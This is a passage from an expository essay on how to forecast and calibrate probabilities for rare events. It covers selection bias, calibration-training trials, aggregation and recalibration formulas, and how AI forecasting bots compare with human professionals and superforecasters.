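The way a checker selects questions can also distort the result. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2035, the answer can be known in 2026 only if it has already happened. A sample of all the questions settled so far therefore contains too many events that occurred. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this bias in 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of the events were scheduled to be settled after the data was collected, but including them raised the share of events that occurred, at a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That hardly matters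 for forecasts near 50%. If the same shift applied to forecasts of 1%, events would seem to happen about two and a half times as often as a perfectly calibrated forecaster had predicted. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which a checker could already have confirmed either answer.

A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can judge rare events well. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions to which specialists had given probabilities between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasters' programme had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. But they note that nobody had tested whether its methods of selecting and training forecasters work for very rare events, and they see good statistical reasons to expect the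 advantage to shrink as events get rarer.

Tetlock and colleagues were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called superforecasting a masquerade. Taleb's group argued that skill at short-range questions is worthless if forecasters miss the one-in-10,000 event that does most of the damage. Tetlock's group accept that their programme was never designed for such events, but object that Taleb's alternative of taking precautions against systemic disasters also needs probabilities. They argue that without them, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, and that no government has the resources to guard against every threat.

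Their illustration of forecasting skill suggests how hard it is to predict rare events. A typical superforecaster who issues enough warnings to catch half of all events also gives false alarms for 16% of the non-events, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. These figures are approximate and apply to questions of middling probability. If the same skill carried over to events with a 1% base rate, only about 3% of a superforecaster's warnings would be right, against 1.6% of an ordinary forecaster's.

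### Known risks and odds scales

The simplest remedy is to compare an unfamiliar risk with familiar ones. Karger tried this during the 80,000 Hours interview by asking the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of about 1.4.

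That is a single anecdote, and the public survey shows how the same technique can go wrong. Lightning deaths are a useful comparison for bee-sting deaths because both are accidental deaths that statisticians count every year, so Rodriguez could reason about which was more common. But knowing how often lightning kills doesn't help people estimate how likely a new technology is to cause extinction. People with no other information may just copy a number from the list.

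Odds of the form "1 in X" let people state small probabilities more precisely than the ten-point steps in Tetlock's long-range study did. Karger and colleagues suggest fixing the probability and asking for the outcome instead. For example, a forecaster would estimate the number of pandemic deaths that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and the number that has a 0.1% chance.

Researchers can test these formats on risks with known frequencies. Karger described an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some formats gave more accurate answers than others for low probabilities. Only a few hundred people had taken part at that point, and Karger warned that the result might not hold up. He proposes starting with risks that have good data and moving in steps to risks that have less. For example, the base rate for lightning deaths is a more reliable guide to this year than to fifty years from now.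 Researchers could measure how accuracy changes across these steps, which would give some idea of how far to trust people's estimates where there is no base rate.

### Forecasting precursors

Some rare disasters have warning signs that are common enough to count, like the O-ring damage on shuttle flights before Challenger. Forecasters can predict such precursors and find out soon whether they were right.

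Karger and colleagues also suggest that forecasters break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. A one-in-a-thousand event might consist of three steps with a 10% chance each, and people have far more practice with 10% than with 0.1%. However, the errors multiply, so someone who overestimates each of the three steps by half ends up with a result more than three times too high. The result also covers only one route to the disaster, so it is too low if there are others. Listing more routes brings back the tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever is listed.

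The persuasion tournament's evidence on precursors is discouraging. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) reports that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-range questions but disagreed strongly about the disasters those questions were meant to foreshadow. If worried and unworried people expect the same thing by 2030, what happens by then can't show who is right about 2100. The institute concluded that it should reward people for finding good questions as carefully as it rewards good forecasts.

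A precursor that doesn't settle an argument may still be useful to someone who has to act. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if early signs had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A tenfold rise would justify spending up to ten times as much on protection, whatever the exact probabilities were.

### Pooling questions and people

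A single forecast of a rare event cannot be checked, so a checker has to pool many of them. An organisation that records every risk it puts between 0.5% and 2% can collect the 300 forecasts it needs, while a person who makes three such forecasts a year would take a century. Pooling tests only the average, so if half of the 1% forecasts should have been 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the record will still look well calibrated.

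Pooling forecasts also helps, and the median forecast in the tournament was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But for small probabilities, how the forecasts are combined matters as much as who made them. Suppose five people say 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, and the ordinary average is 2.2%, nearly all of it from one person. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, is also 0.1%, but it falls to zero if one person says zero. None of these is correct in general. The average is right if one of the five is right and nobody knows which, while the median protects better against someone who doesn't understand the scale.

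Forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict what other skilled forecasters will say, which gives feedback within days. Karger told 80,000 Hours about a test with 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group was paid for accuracy, another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and the third wasn't paid for either. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. The questions were resolved soon, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works when the superforecasters may be wrong.

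### Worlds that can be run again

A simulation, unlike history, can be run many times, so the probability of a rare event in it can be measured by counting how often the event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to test AI models this way. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) took 15 cities from an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused each at two dates, and ran it forward 1,000 times from each date. They then gave 24 AI models a report on the city at that date and asked for the probability of various later events. For 940 of the questions, the event occurred in at most 5% of the runs.

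Every model gave these rare events too high a probability. The true average was 1.5%, and the models' averages ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. No model did better than always answering 5%, though that rule relies on the knowledge that all the events are rare. In a strategy game, the true average for rare events was 2%, and the models' estimates ranged from 13% to 34%.

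Part of this overestimation comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. Someone who knows only that events in these cities happen 10% of the time on average, and gives every event a 10% chance, is perfectly calibrated over all the questions. But the same forecasts are far too high on a subset chosen because the true probabilities were below 5%. The results from the strategy game suggest the same effect, because the models' forecasts hardly followed the true probabilities and were on average too low for events of middling probability and too high for rare ones. In the city game, however, 16 of the 24 models did better on rare events than a base rate taken from the other cities, so most of them had some skill at identifying unlikely events.

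The size of the error also varied with how Lee and colleagues asked, as it did with the public. Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that human forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they could make hundreds of forecasts below 1% and learn the answers the same day.

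## Calibration training and what it changes

Practising on simulated cities would be a new version of an old exercise. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to improve people's calibration by having them state many probabilities and then showing them how often they were right. This usually works for the kind of question people practise on, typically one where a sensible person might be 60% or 80% sure. It is much less clear that the training helps anyone judge a one-in-a-thousand risk.

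### A training session step by step

A typical session uses about 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as which of two rivers is longer.

1. The trainee picks an answer to each question and says how sure she is, from 50% (a guess) to 100%.
2. The trainer marks the answers and groups them by stated confidence.
3. For each group, the trainer plots the share of right answers against the stated confidence. The result is a calibration curve, and a perfectly calibrated person's points lie on its diagonal.
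4. The trainee sees where her curve leaves the diagonal, decides how to adjust, and starts another set.

An imaginary trainee might get these results from her first 200 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 21 | 52% |
| 60% | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 70% | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% |

She was 75% sure on average and right 67% of the time, so she was overconfident by 8 percentage points. That is about normal. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of earlier studies that found an average gap of 9 points.

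The gap at 60% in the table is noise, since she got only one fewer answer right than expected. At 90% she got four fewer right than expected, and a calibrated person would do that badly only about 3% of the time. So in the next set she should say about 80% when she feels 90% sure.

Trainers also use questions with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile. The trainee gives a low and a high figure that she is 90% sure the true value lies between. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her ranges will contain the true value. Douglas Hubbard, whose firm sells calibration training, teaches people to imagine choosing between winning a prize if the true value falls in their range and spinning a wheel that wins the same prize 90% of the time. Someone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure, and should widen the range. The exercise applies de Finetti's definition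 of probability, which is based on betting.

### What carried over to other tasks

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the best-known early trial, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. The trainees improved a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total, so the details are uncertain.

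A badly calibrated person may weigh the evidence badly, or may weigh it well enough but turn a feeling of confidence into the wrong number. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) inferred from how fast trainees improved that they had probably learned to report smaller numbers. Anyone can learn to do that in an hour, but few people could learn to weigh evidence better so quickly.

If so, that would explain why the training didn't always transfer. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and much less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. A trainee who has learned on hard questions to say 80% when she feels 90% sure will be less well calibrated on an easy quiz than she was before.

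Calibration and discrimination also seem to need different kinds of feedback. In an experiment published in 2000, people who got feedback on their own probability judgments became less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who got feedback about the subject matter became better at this, but also more overconfident.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of a well-calibrated profession. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and concluded that forecasters could do this reliably. Few jobs offer such good conditions for learning, because a weather forecaster answers the same question every day, usually learns the answer the next day, and knows how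 often it rains locally at that time of year.

Some companies have tried to create similar conditions. Geologists at Shell had been giving a 40% chance of oil to sites of which fewer than 20% had it. The company asked them to estimate probabilities for old cases from its archives, then told them what the drills had found. Afterwards, about 30% of the sites they gave a 30% chance had oil. In 1997 Hubbard trained 16 analysts at a technology research firm, then asked them and 16 of the firm's clients to judge the same 20 predictions about the computer industry. When the outcomes were known five months later, the analysts were close to perfectly calibrated and the clients were very overconfident.

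Hubbard's result is weak evidence that practice on trivia can improve forecasts of real events. He didn't assign people to the training at random, and the analysts made such predictions for a living. To find out what training does, someone has to train a random half of a large group and then score everyone on real forecasts.

### The Good Judgment Project's one-hour module

The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that produced the superforecasters, tested forecasting training between 2011 and 2015. It was competing in a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran to find better ways of predicting world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the training results. Each year volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain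 date. The project randomly assigned them to a training module that took less than an hour or to no training.

In the first year, the probability module gave five main pieces of advice: find reference classes, look at historical trends, average several estimates, use mathematical models where they exist, and watch for predictable biases. It also explained calibration and how far to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the training told people to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of the case.

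Chang and colleagues illustrate the advice with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the world's 194 countries, or 4%, had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons gives 13%, and counting only countries in the Middle East gives 17%. Analysts said it was highly probable that Iraq had such weapons programmes, and nothing in the record shows that they considered a base rate. To go from 17% to 95%, they would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 95. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which was a good reason to go well above 17%, but the rest of the evidence turned out to be poor.

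The table gives the results for people who forecast on more than 30 questions in the year. The Brier scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier for events that either happen or don't, so someone who always said 50% would get 0.5.

| Year and training | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
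| 1, scenarios | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, both combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, revised module | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, revised module | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A gain of 10% is modest, about the difference between a calibrated forecaster who is 70% sure of every answer and one who is 75% sure. But the training took less than an hour, and the gain lasted through a nine-month season and appeared in all four years on different questions. The trial's main weakness is that it leaves out people who answered 30 questions or fewer, and training may have affected who kept answering. The gain was also smaller in the last two years, after the project had added lessons on politics.

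In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which advice they had used for each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was clearly linked to better accuracy. Forecasts that cited them had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for forecasts that cited no advice. Forecasters cited comparison classes in only 9% of their explanations, and searching for the right information in 45%. Forecasts that cited at least one piece of advice averaged 0.42, worse than those that cited none.

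This fits the earlier findings on base rates, but it does not show that using comparison classes made the forecasts more accurate. Forecasters choose when to use comparison classes, which are easiest to find for questions about common events, and those questions may also be easier to answer. Forecasts that cited a post-mortem, a review of past mistakes, did worst of all, presumably because people hold post-mortems after bad forecasts.

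The first-year scenario module is a better test, because it taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and included no lesson on base rates. It improved scores as much as the probability module did. Either there are several ways to get the same improvement, or both modules worked by making people think harder. Trained forecasters did revise their forecasts more often (4.3 times per question in the third year, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters), and this seemed to explain part of their advantage in two of the four years. Mellers and colleagues report that how often people updated their forecasts was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy in the project.

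### Overconfidence over three years

Moore and colleagues measured calibration in the same project, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely and compared the stated probability with how often that outcome happened. The forecasters were overconfident by only 2 to 3 percentage points. In an earlier study by Tetlock, political experts were overconfident by 12 points, and by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields.

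| Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident and only slightly by making them right more often. The effect did not fade over the year. People in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had also learned almost everything right away.

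Even the untrained forecasters were much better calibrated than people in earlier studies, and Moore and colleagues say they don't know why. The volunteers were unusually well educated and motivated, they knew someone would score them, and they had to give probabilities for every possible outcome.

The small change in overconfidence cannot account for most of the gain in accuracy. By the squared-difference formula for the Brier score, an average error of 4.3 points adds about 0.0018 to the score, and an error of 2.0 points adds 0.0004. The difference is less than a tenth of the first-year gain, which was about 0.02 on the same scale. This calculation is rough because an average hides larger errors at particular levels of confidence. But the scenario module supports the same conclusion, since it improved accuracy without changing calibration. Participants apparently improved mostly in discrimination,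 the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Whether it helps with rare events

IARPA left out questions about events it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the trial shows that training improves forecasts in the middle of the probability range but leaves open whether it improves forecasts of rare events.

Forecasters in the study said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and they were right in only 84% of those cases. So an outcome they had considered impossible happened about one time in six. When they gave an outcome a 95% chance, it happened 90% of the time, so the alternatives happened twice as often as they had estimated. This drop in accuracy near 100% confidence appeared in both trained and untrained groups.

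Part of this comes from how IARPA chose the questions. If experts pick only events that might go either way, anyone who is certain about one of them is more likely than usual to be wrong. Forecasters who say 0% on such questions may be better calibrated about ordinary impossibilities, but training did not stop them from saying 0%.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside 2% of the ranges, but it fell outside 41%. After one round of feedback, this dropped to 23%, so events to which the students gave a 2% chance were still happening more than ten times as often as they should.

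Feedback on very high or low probabilities is also slow, because it takes about 300 forecasts of 1% to detect a threefold error reliably. A trainee who says 99% for 20 of the 200 answers in each session would need 15 sessions to collect that many. The average forecaster in the Good Judgment Project answered only 65 questions in all. Even a weather forecaster who gives some event a 1% chance on 40 days a year would need more than seven years.

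The adjustment people learn for mid-range probabilities can make their estimates of rare events worse. Someone who has learned to say 90% when she feels 99% sure will be better calibrated on general-knowledge questions about rivers. But if she applies the same rule to a dam she is 99% sure will survive the year, she gives it a 10% chance of failing, which is ten times her first estimate and more than a hundred times the rate for the average dam. People already tend to overestimate the probability of remote events when asked about them, and training against overconfidence raises their estimates further.

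### The habit of expecting no change

Practice questions that cover short periods may also teach people to expect that little will happen. The questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 114 days on average. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 65% chance of happening over ten years but only about a 3% chance in 114 days, so a forecaster who says "no" to a hundred questions like this will be right about 97 times.

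Metaculus runs AI forecasting bots to compare language models, and instructs them that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible for questions that settle within a few months, but it would be poor advice for questions about the next 25 years or about a quantity that doubles every year.

The first version of the Good Judgment Project's module had five principles, one of which was to use historical trends cautiously. By the third year that principle was gone, and the new political lessons included a reminder about wildcards and "black swans" (rare events that nobody expects). The module never taught people to assume no change. It did come to cover trends less and sudden shocks more, although a forecaster can go wrong by missing either.

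The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress look like the kind of mistake that such training would encourage. But there is little evidence that training caused them, because superforecasters are chosen for their success on short-term questions, which could explain the underestimates equally well. To test the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to receive training or not, then ask both groups to forecast the same fast-growing quantities several years ahead.

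Defenders of training can reply that it teaches a way of reasoning, and that people who learn to look for a base rate and check how long a period the question covers will do the same for rare events. The project's results lend this some support. The gains came on elections, wars, treaties and exchange rates, with new questions each year, so the skill transferred between subjects. It transferred much more widely than the training Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied, probably because the module taught a procedure as well as correcting people's numbers. Mellers and colleagues also found that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so the difference between 63% and 60% carried some information.

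All of this evidence comes from the same range of probabilities and from questions that settled within about a year and a half. Skill that transfers from elections to treaties may not transfer from 30% probabilities to 0.3% ones. The persuasion tournament gives some reason to doubt that it does, because accuracy on its short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to 2100. Still, the parts of the module that don't depend on feedback are the most likely to help with rare events. A forecaster can learn to start from a count and convert it to the right period without ever seeing a rare event happen, but she needs results to learn how much to trust her feeling that something is "almost impossible".

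### Averaging forecasts and correcting them afterwards

Instead of training the forecasters, the people who use their forecasts can correct the numbers. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, point out that training people to be better calibrated has proved difficult and is often impractical, while a correction needs no cooperation from the forecaster. The simplest version raises the odds to a power γ:

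corrected odds = (stated odds)^γ

If γ is above 1, the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. If γ is below 1, it pulls them toward 50%, which corrects for overconfidence. Analysts choose the γ that would have given the best scores on past forecasts. The table shows how the formula changes four forecasts.

| Stated probability | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
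| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |

The Good Judgment Project averaged the logarithms of its forecasters' odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then applied this correction with a γ estimated from the data, usually above 1. Mellers and colleagues report that this beat a simple average by as much as 60%, far more than the gain from training. About 86% of the combined forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

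An average forecast needs to be moved further from 50% because different people know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces would multiply the likelihood ratios and get 84%. Setting γ to 2 gives the same answer.

The same correction can fail badly for rare events. Suppose the base rate is 1% and two forecasters each have separate evidence that raises it to 5%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 22%. With γ at 2, the formula turns their average of 5% into 0.28%, lowering the forecast when it should raise it. This happens because the formula, like Thorn's for merging reference classes, treats 50% as the neutral point rather than the base rate.

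The remedy is to measure each forecast against the base rate, by taking the ratio of the stated odds to the base-rate odds and raising it to the power γ. Han and Budescu partly do this for forecasts that divide the probability among several outcomes. With nine ranges for inflation, their neutral point is one in nine for each. That is better than 50%, but it still assumes that every range is equally likely to begin with.

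Choosing γ is also hard for rare events. Analysts usually pick the value that gives the best Brier score, which is almost the same whether a remote event was forecast at 1% or 0.01%. A γ that suits elections could therefore cut a well-judged 1% forecast to 0.01% with almost no effect on the score. The right value also differs between people. Han and Budescu give the example of two professional economists who forecast the same inflation figure in 2001. The best γ, calculated afterwards, was 0.62 for the overconfident economist and 3.91 for the underconfident one.

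### AI forecasters

AI systems are the newest alternative to training people, and they have improved quickly. Metaculus regularly enters a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters on the same questions and compares them using a logarithmic score, on which zero means a tie. The bots are programs that search the news and get a probability from one or more language models. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team was 20.03 points behind. In the spring of 2026, it was 1.25 points behind on 99 questions, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

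Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, again in the professionals' favour and again well within chance. Individual professionals still had an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot, compared with nine of ten in the spring.

Averaging forecasts helped the bots, but including too many bots made the average worse. In the spring, the best bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around 2 below. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below, far worse than the team of ten. Averaging cancels errors that differ between forecasters, but bots that run on the same few language models probably share many of their errors, and weak bots lower the average score.

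ForecastBench, a separate test, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and a forecaster can mostly answer them by looking up a base rate. Many AI systems probably now beat superforecasters on these. Other questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. On these, one system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. The comparison is imperfect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for the different questions asked since.

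Dominus (*The Copier Line*, 2026) objects that the market questions measure less than they seem to. Forecasters in the test see the market's current price, so anyone can do well by copying it. By August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the market price will tie whatever their skill. This part of the result is therefore weak evidence that AI systems judge one-off events as well as superforecasters do.

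Like the training trials, the AI results are limited evidence about rare events. Metaculus's spring questions all settled between January and May and covered matters such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A tie with professionals on such questions doesn't show much about whether either side can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one. The simulated cities and strategy games, where models overestimated rare events, are a more direct test.

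Unlike a human trainee, an AI system can make thousands of forecasts in a day, so developers could find out how often its 1% forecasts come true and correct them with a γ fitted to rare events alone. The easiest source of such forecasts is frequently updated data such as daily share prices, where a fall of a given size may happen on one day in a hundred. But a system that is well calibrated about rare falls in share prices may not be well calibrated about wars, which is the problem of transfer that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff encountered in 1980.
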